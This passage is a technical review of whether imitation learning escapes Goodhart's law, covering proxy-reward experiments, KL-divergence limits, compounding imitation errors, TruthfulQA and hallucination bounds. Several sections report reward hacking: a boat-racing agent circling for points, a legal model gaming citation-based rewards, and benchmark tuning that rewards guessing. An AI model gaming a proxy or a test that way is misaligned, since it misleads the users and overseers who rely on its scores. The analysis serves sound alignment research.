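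### Experiments with reward maximization

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measured how often optimizing a proxy eventually reduces the true reward. The researchers used four kinds of small simulated worlds, including grids and randomly generated networks of states. In each run, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. For each proxy, they computed policies at many levels of optimization pressure, from random behavior to the best policy for that proxy.

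The experiments gave 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimization pressure increased. In the rest, the strongest optimization gave as much true reward as any weaker level tested. So optimizing an imperfect proxy as hard as possible was usually harmless in these worlds, although the percentage depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and rewards.

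The explanation also involves a boundary. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. Plotted as points, the descriptions of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function increases in a fixed direction across it. Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and move along that face, which may reduce the true reward. This reduction is less likely when the angle between the two rewards' directions is small.

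An exact imitator occupies the same point in the solid as the demonstrator, and log-loss training doesn't push it toward a higher proxy reward. The experiments didn't test this, because they included no demonstrators or imitators. They also can't show whether an imitator would earn more true reward than an optimized policy, since that depends on how good the demonstrator is.

The researchers tested a compromise, optimizing the proxy but stopping early. Their method needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it stops once further optimization could reduce some possible true reward within that limit. It prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. In the random networks the average loss was about 10% but the median was close to 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for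 most of the loss.

Later work on language models has found that the true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Citations and jargon were almost absent before training and became common in some outputs afterward. A model that exactly imitated the original would have used them just as rarely.

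*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't have to reduce the true value. If the proxy U always equals the true value V plus the same constant, every score is wrong but the outputs are still ranked correctly. The paper also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover as optimization increases. A developer therefore can't assume that a little optimization is safe or that a lot is harmful.

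### Selection that people have already done

The clerk's imitator has averages of zero because the clerk doesn't select, but many people do. Suppose an editor writes five headlines for each article, tests them briefly and publishes the one that gets the most clicks. If clicks and true quality follow the same model as the 1,000 drafts, the published headlines average about 1.6 for U and 0.8 for V. An imitator trained on the published headlines matches both averages when it writes just one headline per article, even though its training never uses click counts.

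The imitator inherits the editor's gain in quality along with the misleading scores. If the editor's choices had gone far enough to reach a boundary like the circle, the imitator would inherit the loss as well, and would write clickbait because the editor published it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention several proxies that people already select on. Institutions use citation counts to judge scientists, and online platforms promote material that gets clicks or watch time, which critics have linked to misinformation, polarization and anger. An imitator trained on the decisions of an admissions officer who ranks applicants by grades will also favor applicants with high grades, including those who are good only at exams. Imitation adds no further selection to what is already in the data, unless someone then ranks the imitator's outputs.

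### Unfamiliar inputs

Manheim and Garrabrant also count "out of sample prediction", in which a model predicts cases unlike those in its data, as a form of extremal Goodhart. Their example is fitting a simple curve to data in which the more complicated terms are too small to notice.

Suppose the parcel clerk pays 95% of a $50 claim and 50% of a $500 claim, with the share falling by one percentage point for every extra $10. If the records contain only claims below $50, an imitator may learn to pay a flat 97.5%. On those claims, its payments are within about $1.25 of the clerk's. On a $500 claim, it pays about $488, whereas the clerk would have paid $250.

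This can happen without anyone selecting large claims. Customers may start sending more valuable parcels, or the imitator's small errors may lead it into situations that the clerk never faced. The imitator's training loss would not show the problem, since the records contain no such claims.

Whether this is a Goodhart effect again depends partly on the definition. If an extremal effect requires selection pressure, the $500 claim is an ordinary prediction error, and the argument that imitation avoids Goodhart's law still holds. But the company still loses $238 because, as in other extremal cases, it relied on a pattern outside the range where anyone had checked it.

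## How close to human behavior does a low training loss bring the policy?

An exact copy of the demonstrator has no log-loss beyond the demonstrator's own, but every real imitator has some. The argument for imitation therefore holds only if a policy with a small extra loss behaves almost like a human. Leaving out something people do can raise log-loss far more than adding something they never do, so a policy with a small extra loss may still do things no human would.

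### Two directions of KL divergence

The extra loss, KL(p‖q), is an average over the demonstrator's actions. Swapping the two policies gives KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) × ln[q(a)/p(a)], an average over the imitator's actions. The table compares the two quantities for an imitator that makes one kind of mistake and otherwise chooses actions in the same proportions as the demonstrator.

| Imitator's mistake | Log-loss direction, KL(p‖q) | Reverse direction, KL(q‖p) |
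|---|---|---|
| Never takes an action that the human takes 1% of the time | Infinite | 0.01 nats |
| Takes an action 1% of the time that the human never takes | 0.01 nats | Infinite |

Developers use the log-loss direction partly because they can compute it using only the imitator's probabilities for recorded human actions. To compute the reverse direction, they would need the human's probabilities for the imitator's actions, which nobody knows.

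Suppose the imitator copies the human policy p 99% of the time and follows r, which can be any policy, the other 1%, so that q = 0.99p + 0.01r. Since q(a) is never less than 0.99 × p(a), the extra loss per action is at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. Over 100 independent actions, the chance that at least one comes from r is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If r deletes customer records, the imitator will probably delete some within its first 100 letters.

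For the second parcel clerk, whose choices have an entropy of 0.80 nats, this contamination raises the loss to 0.81. An imitator that refunds the postage 76% of the time instead of 70%, and otherwise makes her other choices in the same proportions as she does, also has a loss of 0.81. The loss therefore doesn't distinguish a slightly too generous imitator from one that occasionally destroys records. This example is a worst case, because in a real system r is whatever mistakes the model makes, and many of them will be harmless.

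### What a small loss does guarantee

Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event to at most √(KL/2), for every r. With an extra loss of 0.01 nats, the probability of any event under the imitator differs from its probability under the human by at most about 7 percentage points.

Extra losses add up over a sequence. For 100 independent actions, the total is about 1 nat, which gives a limit of 71 percentage points, not far above the 63% in the example. At about 200 actions, the limit reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules anything out.

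*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how this distance limits the loss of reward. When each situation includes the whole history so far, as in text generation, the total variation distance between the imitator's and demonstrator's histories equals the largest possible shortfall in the imitator's expected reward, across all reward functions whose total over a task lies between 0 and 1. Pinsker's inequality therefore limits how far imitation can move the average of any such quantity, whether it is a proxy U or the true goal V.

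Low loss puts a tighter limit on how often the imitator does things the demonstrator never does. If the imitator does them with probability s over a whole task, only 1 − s is left for everything else, so the extra loss over the task is at least −ln(1 − s). A company that wants s below one in a million can be sure of it only if the extra loss over the task is below about a millionth of a nat. For a task of 1,000 words, that is a billionth of a nat per word. Developers have only a rough estimate of the entropy of human text, so they can't confirm that the extra loss is that small.

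### Good likelihood, bad samples

A model can have a low loss even when almost all of its output is useless. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes an image generator that uses an excellent model 1% of the time and a bad one, such as random noise, 99% of the time. Its loss exceeds the excellent model's by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. The losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so this generator may still rank near the top.

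Conversely, a program that stores its training images and returns them with invisible noise produces convincing pictures but assigns a low likelihood to new images. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent for high-dimensional data.

The extra loss is so small because the generator chooses between its two models once per image, not once per pixel. An imitator that made the same choice once per 1,000-word letter would have an extra loss of at most 0.005 nats per word, even if 99% of its letters were bad.

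Such a generator can still do well at other tasks. Theis and colleagues show that when it fills in the missing part of a real image, the visible part fits the excellent model so much better that nearly all the weight shifts to that model. By the same reasoning, the letter-writing imitator would complete half-finished human letters well but write bad ones from scratch, so a test that always starts from human text would miss the problem. A developer who plotted the loss word by word would be more likely to notice it, because almost all of the extra loss would fall on the first few words.

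### The robot that copies only failures

Christiano's objection in *Against mimicry* is about a machine that cannot do what the human does. In his example, a person stacks blocks to train a robot. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs about 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

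Christiano considers a robot that imitates a person stacking blocks. The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. Christiano argues that under many natural definitions, the best imitation is for the robot to fail every time. This maximizes the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing, makes them hardest to tell apart, and minimizes the KL divergence between them.

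He doesn't specify the direction of the KL divergence, and the answer depends on it. The last column of the table covers a slightly modified example, in which the robot succeeds quickly by luck once in 1,000 trials.

| Robot's usual behavior | Reverse direction | Log-loss direction | Log-loss direction, with lucky successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | ln 20, about 3.0 nats | Infinite | 6.36 nats |
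| Slow success 95%, failure 5% | Infinite | Infinite | 6.51 nats |
| Always slow success | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Christiano is right in the reverse direction, since any slow success makes the loss infinite. In the log-loss direction, every policy has infinite loss because the robot never produces the fast successes that make up most of the data, so log-loss gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. If the robot occasionally gets a lucky fast success, two of the policies have finite loss, and constant failure has the lower loss by 0.15 nats. Putting probability on slow successes doesn't reduce the loss, because the data contain none.

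Michael Cohen, who co-wrote *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, replied to Christiano in the discussion of Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?*. He doesn't see why a good approximation of ideal sequence prediction would fail to do what people want. He accepts that an imitator could fail like the robot if it had too little data or approximated ideal prediction poorly. But he argues that it will learn whatever human abilities it is able to learn, and that wanting it to simply solve the task amounts to wishing for a safe, more capable kind of AI.

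This reply defends the safety of imitation better than its usefulness. The robot can't learn fast stacking, so it will still fail even if it learns everything it can. Cohen's own proposal avoids part of the problem because it records what a group of people type on a keyboard, and a computer can press any key a person can. The computer may still be unable to predict the keystrokes of someone writing a difficult proof, and it could then produce text that resembles a proof but is wrong.

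Another participant in the discussion worried about an imitator that learns to plan before it learns the limits of human planning. Cohen answered that the data would quickly rule out any hypothesis in which the human is a superhuman planner, because people don't act like one. The participant called this a very good argument but imagined that neural networks learn differently from an ideal predictor. A network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the human limits, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Neither offered experimental evidence.

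### Two proposed repairs

One fix is to score the imitator only on the features that matter. If the scoring rule ignores time, fast and slow successes count as the same outcome, and a robot that succeeds slowly in 95% of attempts matches the person perfectly. But someone has to decide that time doesn't matter, and the rule then places no limit on how long the robot takes.

jessicat describes a more elaborate version. The system infers a reward function that would explain the human's actions, assuming that the human pursues it imperfectly, and then acts by pursuing the same reward in the same imperfect way. This brings back a reward that the system tries to raise. jessicat hopes that such a crude model of a human would not lead to extreme solutions, and suggests looking for realistic cases in which it does.

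In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a post on the website Arbital, Christiano proposes the other repair, which is to have the human perform the task in a way that the machine can copy. His setup has a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Eva, the evaluator, tries to tell whether Hugh or Arthur did the work. Hugh and Arthur each try to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. In the block example, Hugh would start stacking slowly, and Arthur could then copy a successful attempt.

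The method works only for behavior that both Hugh and Arthur can produce, which Christiano calls the "intersection" of their abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the method can't produce any movement. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgments well enough to know what to change. Cohen thought the method might combine the worst of both approaches, or at least do no better than plain imitation.

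*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, also on Arbital, describes a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. Eva may learn that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy Eva then chases stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. The remedy is for the human to stop collecting stars and for Eva to learn a new rule. The post adds that researchers already do something similar informally by choosing tasks and demonstrations that their systems can copy.

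### How errors compound

An imitator's mistakes can lead it into situations the demonstrator never faced. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the possible damage grows with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert visits. The imitator's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, because the imitator has T chances to make a mistake and each mistake can raise the penalty on up to T steps.

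Suppose a self-driving car makes 100 steering decisions per drive and gets each one wrong with probability 0.001. If mistakes had no later effects, it would average 0.1 bad steps per drive. If any mistake left it in a ditch for the rest of the drive, it would average 4.9, which is below the bound of 10.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, offer a remedy when the expert is still available. In their method, DAgger, the imitator acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the imitator reached, and the imitator is retrained with those answers added to the data. If the imitator then disagrees with the expert at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. This is a large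 improvement when an expert could quickly recover from a mistake, but not when the car is stuck in a ditch, because u is then about as large as T.

Foster and colleagues found that training on log-loss can remove the dependence on task length without further help from the expert. They assume that one of N candidate policies is exactly the expert's, that the developer has n independent recordings of the whole task, and that the total reward lies between 0 and R. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator's expected reward falls short by at most

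8R × ln(2N/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R, regardless of how many steps the task has.

The proof uses the fact that the imitator and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the imitator's. The older analysis bounds this chance by adding up T separate chances of error, whereas Foster and colleagues bound it for the whole recording at once.

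Task length can still affect the shortfall through R and N. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to T. If the system also learns a separate policy for each step, ln N grows with T too, and the growth becomes quadratic again.

The guarantee is weaker for human demonstrators, who usually vary their behavior. In general, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. Task length still doesn't matter if the total reward stays within a fixed range. But if every step can earn a reward of 1, the number of recordings needed can grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method avoids this in the worst case, even with access to the expert.

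They also tested a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. After they rescaled the rewards to remove the effect of task length, the imitators did about as well on long tasks as on short ones, and slightly better on long ones in the Atari game.

### When no candidate matches the demonstrator

All these guarantees for log-loss assume that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. If they don't, part of the extra loss remains however long training continues, as *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) describes for language models. Minimizing log-loss may then also lead to a poor choice among the candidates.

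The second clerk makes a false promise of compensation in one letter out of 10,000. Suppose the developer has only two candidate policies. Policy A never makes the false promise but otherwise copies her exactly. Policy B chooses at random among refunding, asking, refusing and making the false promise. If the records contain even one false promise, A has an infinite loss, while B has a loss of 1.39 nats per letter. Log-loss training therefore selects B, which makes the false promise in a quarter of its letters.

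Real language models give every word fragment some probability, so their losses stay finite. Rohatgi and colleagues studied how much farther from the demonstrator the trained policy can still be than the best candidate. They measure the distance between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√p − √q)², taken over whole histories. It is 0 for identical policies and 2 for policies that never produce the same history. They assume that the demonstrator's probability for any action is at most W times any candidate's. With enough data, log-loss training then finds a policy whose squared distance from the demonstrator is at most about T × ln W times the best candidate's, apart from a factor that depends on how often the procedure may fail. Without such a limit, no finite multiple holds in general, as with the two candidates for the clerk.

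The worst-case shortfall in reward depends on the distance rather than its square, so it grows with √T. If a task becomes 100 times longer and the best candidate remains equally close, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall becomes ten times larger.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no choice of per-step loss can fully solve the problem. For any method that adds up such losses, the squared distance is in some cases at least proportional to T times the best available. In their construction, however, the best candidate's squared distance is only 2^−T, so the theorem rules out a better general guarantee but doesn't show that the effect is large in ordinary systems. A method that compares whole histories avoids this growth with T, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

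### Robots and noisy demonstrations

Imitation errors can grow faster in robots that choose continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, than in language models. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a robot's errors can grow exponentially with task length even when the expert is simple and the physical system is stable. For language models, which choose from a fixed list of word fragments, the growth is at most polynomial. An imitator can choose exactly the right fragment, but it will almost certainly get a force slightly wrong at every step.

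*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) analyzes a common remedy, in which the robot predicts k actions and carries them all out before observing again. Under a standard limit on prediction error, a policy that predicts one action at a time can have error that grows as 2^T over T steps. If the robot predicts whole chunks well, the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k). Over 20 steps, chunks of four reduce the growth factor from about a million to about 3,100. Predicting each action from earlier observations gives the same reduction, so the benefit doesn't depend on shortening the task.

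How often an imitating robot fails also depends on the controller that carries out its actions. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyzes robots whose controller turns each target position into motor forces. A stiff, lightly damped controller amplifies the imitator's errors more than a soft, heavily damped one. A developer who picks the controller setting with the lowest prediction loss may therefore pick one that makes the robot fail more often.

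Noise in the demonstrations is a separate problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers recordings in which noise corrupts the expert's actions at rate η. Its guarantee for recovering the clean policy from recordings alone contains a factor of 1/(1 − η)^(T+2), where T is the number of steps. At a noise rate of 1%, this factor is about 2.8 for 100 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. The paper proves that no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. This matters to a developer who wants to copy what a person meant to do. A developer who wants to copy the person's slips as well can treat the noise as part of the person's policy.

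These are mostly worst-case results, and imitation often works in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that methods that use human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods they were compared with could not.

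## Is likelihood itself a proxy objective?

Training on log-loss raises the likelihood a model assigns to recorded human actions. Critics of the argument for imitation give two arguments that this likelihood is itself a proxy.

The finite-data objection is that a developer wants a policy that matches the human but can only measure the likelihood it assigns to a limited set of records. The wrong-target objection is that matching the human is a stand-in for what people want, such as true answers or fair refunds. The wrong-target objection would still apply to a perfect copy of a careless clerk, even though the finite-data objection would not, because the copy would repeat the clerk's mistakes.

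### The case against likelihood

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made the wrong-target objection in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where they argued for training on human judgments. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. The standard method was to maximize the likelihood of summaries that the posters had written. Stiennon and colleagues call this a rough proxy for summary quality.

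One of their reasons is that likelihood treats important and unimportant errors alike. Suppose a clerk always writes "sorry" and always refunds $50. An imitator that writes "apologies" half the time has an extra log-loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and so does one that refunds $500 half the time. Another reason is that a model has to assign probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. They also mention that quality can drop when a model continues its own text, because its inputs then differ from those in training.

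Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made a similar complaint about GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI had trained it to predict text from web pages, but users wanted it to follow instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang and colleagues therefore call the training objective "misaligned". Christiano, who criticized the copycat, co-wrote both papers.

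Their remedy began with more imitation. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with log-loss before they used any reward. Raters preferred the resulting model to GPT-3, and preferred a version trained further on a reward model even more. So part of the mismatch came from imitating the writers of web pages, who are poor models for an assistant, and a developer can correct that part by imitating someone else.

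*Take Goodhart Seriously* extends both objections to every kind of training. It divides the extra loss of a trained system into three parts, none of which can be negative. For log-loss, this gives:

KL(p‖q) = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error.

Each of the three errors arises when a system fails one of the conditions for an exact copy. The model class must contain the demonstrator's policy, there must be enough data, and training must succeed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of approximation error, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two openings are equally common, it picks the wrong ending, "her mind" or "his mind", at least half the time. Only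 estimation error comes from a change of objective, because the algorithm minimizes the loss on the records instead of the expected loss on new cases.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* also argues that human preferences are too vague and context-dependent for any formula to capture fully. It considers severe Goodhart failure a plausible default for general-purpose systems under continued optimization, because the error can grow in any respect that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This argument fits the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a system rewarded for points learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race. It fits log-loss less well, because expected log-loss depends on the probability the model assigns to every action people take in every situation in the data. Log-loss therefore leaves behavior unconstrained mainly in situations that the data don't cover.

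### When does pushing a proxy do harm?

Defenders of imitation can concede that likelihood is a proxy but reply that a proxy produces a Goodhart effect only if optimizing it further worsens results on the true goal. They can add that maximizing likelihood perfectly would reproduce human behavior, not push behavior to an extreme.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth studies when maximizing a proxy does harm. He uses a model by the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the world has several features, each with a lowest possible value, and increasing any of them uses some of a shared, limited resource. True value depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some and rises whenever one of those increases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, since any resources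 used on an omitted feature could have raised the proxy instead.

In Neth's example, people care about happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best outcome has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A planner who measures only happiness ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if both features started at 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if both started at 2. Neth therefore measures the loss from a proxy both against the best possible outcome and against the starting point.

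The theorem doesn't apply to likelihood, because likelihood doesn't keep rising with any feature of behavior. It stops rising once the second parcel clerk's imitator gives refunds as often as she does, so training doesn't push refunds higher at the expense of everything else.

Neth's two measures are still useful. In the earlier example, the clerk's customer ratings average 3.5, and always refunding averages 4. If those ratings measure true value, a perfect imitator of the clerk falls 0.5 short of always refunding. Whether training helps depends on where the policy starts. Learning to copy the clerk improves a policy that chooses among her three actions at random, which averages 2.7. But a policy that always refunds gets worse, so training toward even a harmless optimum can make a system worse if it already outperforms its demonstrator.

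The Reddit experiment fits the defenders' prediction about where optimizing likelihood leads. Raters gave the top score, 7 out of 7, to 23% of the posters' own summaries and 20% of those by a 6.7-billion-parameter imitator. When Stiennon and colleagues further trained a model of the same size using a reward model, it got the top score 45% of the time. The feedback-trained model also wrote longer summaries, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred them to the posters' about 65% of the time. Imitation came close to human quality here, and optimizing a different proxy went well beyond it. However, the researchers had every model take the most probable next word fragment, so the imitator wasn't simply sampling from its learned distribution.

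### Overfitting

Gao and colleagues also describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. A small example shows the familiar rise and fall.

Suppose a developer has only ten letters by the second clerk, who truly refunds 70% of the time, asks for details 20% and refuses 10%. The ten letters contain eight refunds, two requests for details and no refusals. A sample of ten of her letters has no refusals about 35% of the time. The policy with the highest likelihood on these records refunds 80% of the time, asks for details 20% and never refuses. The table shows an imitator that starts with equal probabilities for the three actions and moves in a straight line toward that policy.

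| Share of the way | Refund, ask, refuse | Log-loss on the ten letters | Expected log-loss on new letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 57%, 27%, 17% | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 68%, 23%, 8% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 75%, 21%, 3% | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 79.5%, 20.1%, 0.3% | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.50 | Infinite |

The loss on the records falls throughout training, but the loss on new letters starts to rise again about three-quarters of the way through. This is a Goodhart effect by the defenders' own criterion. Their reply describes the minimum of the expected loss, but the algorithm moves toward the minimum of the loss on ten letters.

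This effect is milder than most for two reasons. First, the final policy's probabilities differ from the clerk's by at most 10 percentage points, and the policy does nothing that she doesn't do, although an overfitted policy may do much worse in situations missing from the records. Second, the developer can measure the true goal directly by keeping some letters out of training, and can stop when the loss on them starts to rise. Neth recommends the same remedy for proxies in general, but it requires someone to notice when true value is falling. If the goal is to match the clerk, new letters from the clerk are enough to detect this.

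Checking the loss on held-out demonstrations isn't enough if the goal is to satisfy users. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their contractors' demonstrations for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The held-out loss began to rise after the first epoch, but further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

This result supports the wrong-target objection, since even likelihood on new human data moved in the opposite direction from people's preferences. This may be because log-loss rises steeply when a model is confident about a wording the contractor didn't use, although a reader may find the model's wording just as good. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final demonstration-trained model by its reward-model score, so they had already added some selection to imitation.

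### Do better imitators repeat more falsehoods?

More data reduces overfitting, but it may also help a model learn the false beliefs that are common in its training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high likelihood on the training distribution. They wrote 817 questions on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories to elicit such answers.

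Lin and colleagues asked language models what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave an irrelevant but true answer about mirrors reflecting light. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In most of the model families they tested, the largest models were the least truthful. In one family, GPT-Neo/J, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. Larger models generally predict text better, so likelihood, the proxy, improved as the truthfulness score fell.

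Whether this is a Goodhart effect depends on how one defines the true goal. Larger models were worse at avoiding false statements. But Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, and the larger models gave more informative answers, so the fall in the truthfulness score doesn't show whether they were also worse at informing people correctly. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, while 42% were false and informative, so about a third of its informative answers were true.

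The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions also raises doubts. They tested an initial set on the largest GPT-3 and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. Some of that model's poor performance is therefore a result of the selection. But there are several reasons to think that imitation explains much of the pattern:

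- The GPT-Neo/J models showed a similar decline, although the researchers didn't use them to select questions.
- When the researchers changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Rephrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores.

The models wrote their answers by choosing the most probable next word fragment at every step. This can make a model always repeat a misconception that most writers share. This way of choosing words can't explain the whole result, because Lin and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version that compared the probabilities of fixed answers. On that version, the GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

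A human participant gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions, but had internet access and a suggested two minutes per question. The figure therefore doesn't measure the demonstrators, the people who wrote the training text, including any jokes, fiction and superstition in it. A perfect imitator would match those writers rather than the participant. The results are compatible with the defenders' claim that maximizing likelihood ends at human behavior, but they show that human behavior can be a low standard for truthfulness.

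Lin and colleagues added results for newer systems from several companies. New mechanisms improved these systems' scores, but they still scored well below the participant. Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward-trained models gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, although their smallest model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. These gains came from changes to the training or the system, so they don't show whether an even larger model trained to imitate web text would repeat more falsehoods. All the models in these comparisons date from 2022 or earlier.

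### Confident errors from accurate data

An imitator can also state falsehoods that no demonstrator ever wrote. Suppose that people who write about an obscure person's birthday give the correct date 90% of the time and otherwise say they don't know it. An imitator that has never seen the date minimizes its expected log-loss by answering "I don't know" 10% of the time and dividing the other 90% evenly among the 365 dates. It then gives a wrong date about 90% of the time. Answering "I don't know" 90% of the time instead would raise its expected log-loss from 5.6 to 7.4 nats.

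The people who wrote the training data were confident because they knew the date. Training a model on log-loss teaches it to give a date as often as they did, but can't teach it a fact that is missing from the data.

Kalai and colleagues study a general version of this example, with facts that follow no pattern. They prove that, with probability of at least 99%, a model's error rate is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

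Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that give the only answer in the data to a particular question. The number m is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between a model's probabilities and the actual frequencies.

If 20% of the examples are one-time facts and δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues' simple rule, that the error rate is at least the share of one-time facts, is therefore accurate only for very large datasets. They also show that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to that share, so the rule is close to the best possible one.

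Kalai and colleagues show that if δ isn't zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the expected loss, so training on log-loss tends to make δ small. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but only because its answers don't match the frequencies in the data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that good text predictors should hallucinate (make up plausible falsehoods) even under ideal conditions. It adds that later training reduces these errors but makes calibration worse.

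This is the most serious case for the finite-data objection. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an exact copy of an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but they say it would require an impractical amount of data. With less data, the policy that best predicts human text can behave worse than every human who wrote it. By the defenders' criterion, whether this is a Goodhart effect depends on where training starts. Training a system that admits ignorance to make calibrated guesses instead raises likelihood and produces more false statements, whereas training one that starts from random text probably makes it more accurate.

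Chatbots make confident errors partly because of imitation and partly because of how they are tested. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who optimizes a system for such tests rewards guessing. This is ordinary Goodhart's law with a test score as the proxy, and it would encourage guessing even in a system that began by admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the system to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90% confident, then giving one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. Guessing at lower confidence would then reduce the expected score.

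### Searching for the likeliest output

Training maximizes likelihood by searching for a policy that gives a fixed set of human actions a high probability. Some systems also maximize likelihood when they run, by searching for the output to which a fixed policy gives the highest probability. The defenders' reply doesn't cover this second search, which does push likelihood to an extreme.

Suppose an exact imitator of the second clerk answers 100 unrelated letters by plain sampling. About 98% of the time, it grants between 60 and 80 refunds. But the single most probable sequence of decisions is 100 refunds, with a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Each sequence with 70 refunds is less probable, but there are vastly more such sequences. Because the imitator is exact, the all-refund result comes entirely from searching for the most probable sequence. That search also drops everything that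 a minority of people do.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched for the most likely translation under a neural translation system and found that it was often the empty string. To see how this can happen, suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of stopping before it writes anything, and its most likely full translation has 20 words, each with a probability of 0.6 given the words before it. The full translation then has a probability of about 0.6^20, or 0.004%. The empty string is about 27 times as likely, so an exhaustive search returns it, while plain sampling would return it only about once in 1,000 sentences.

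Searching for highly probable text also produces repetitive passages in longer texts, as Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*.

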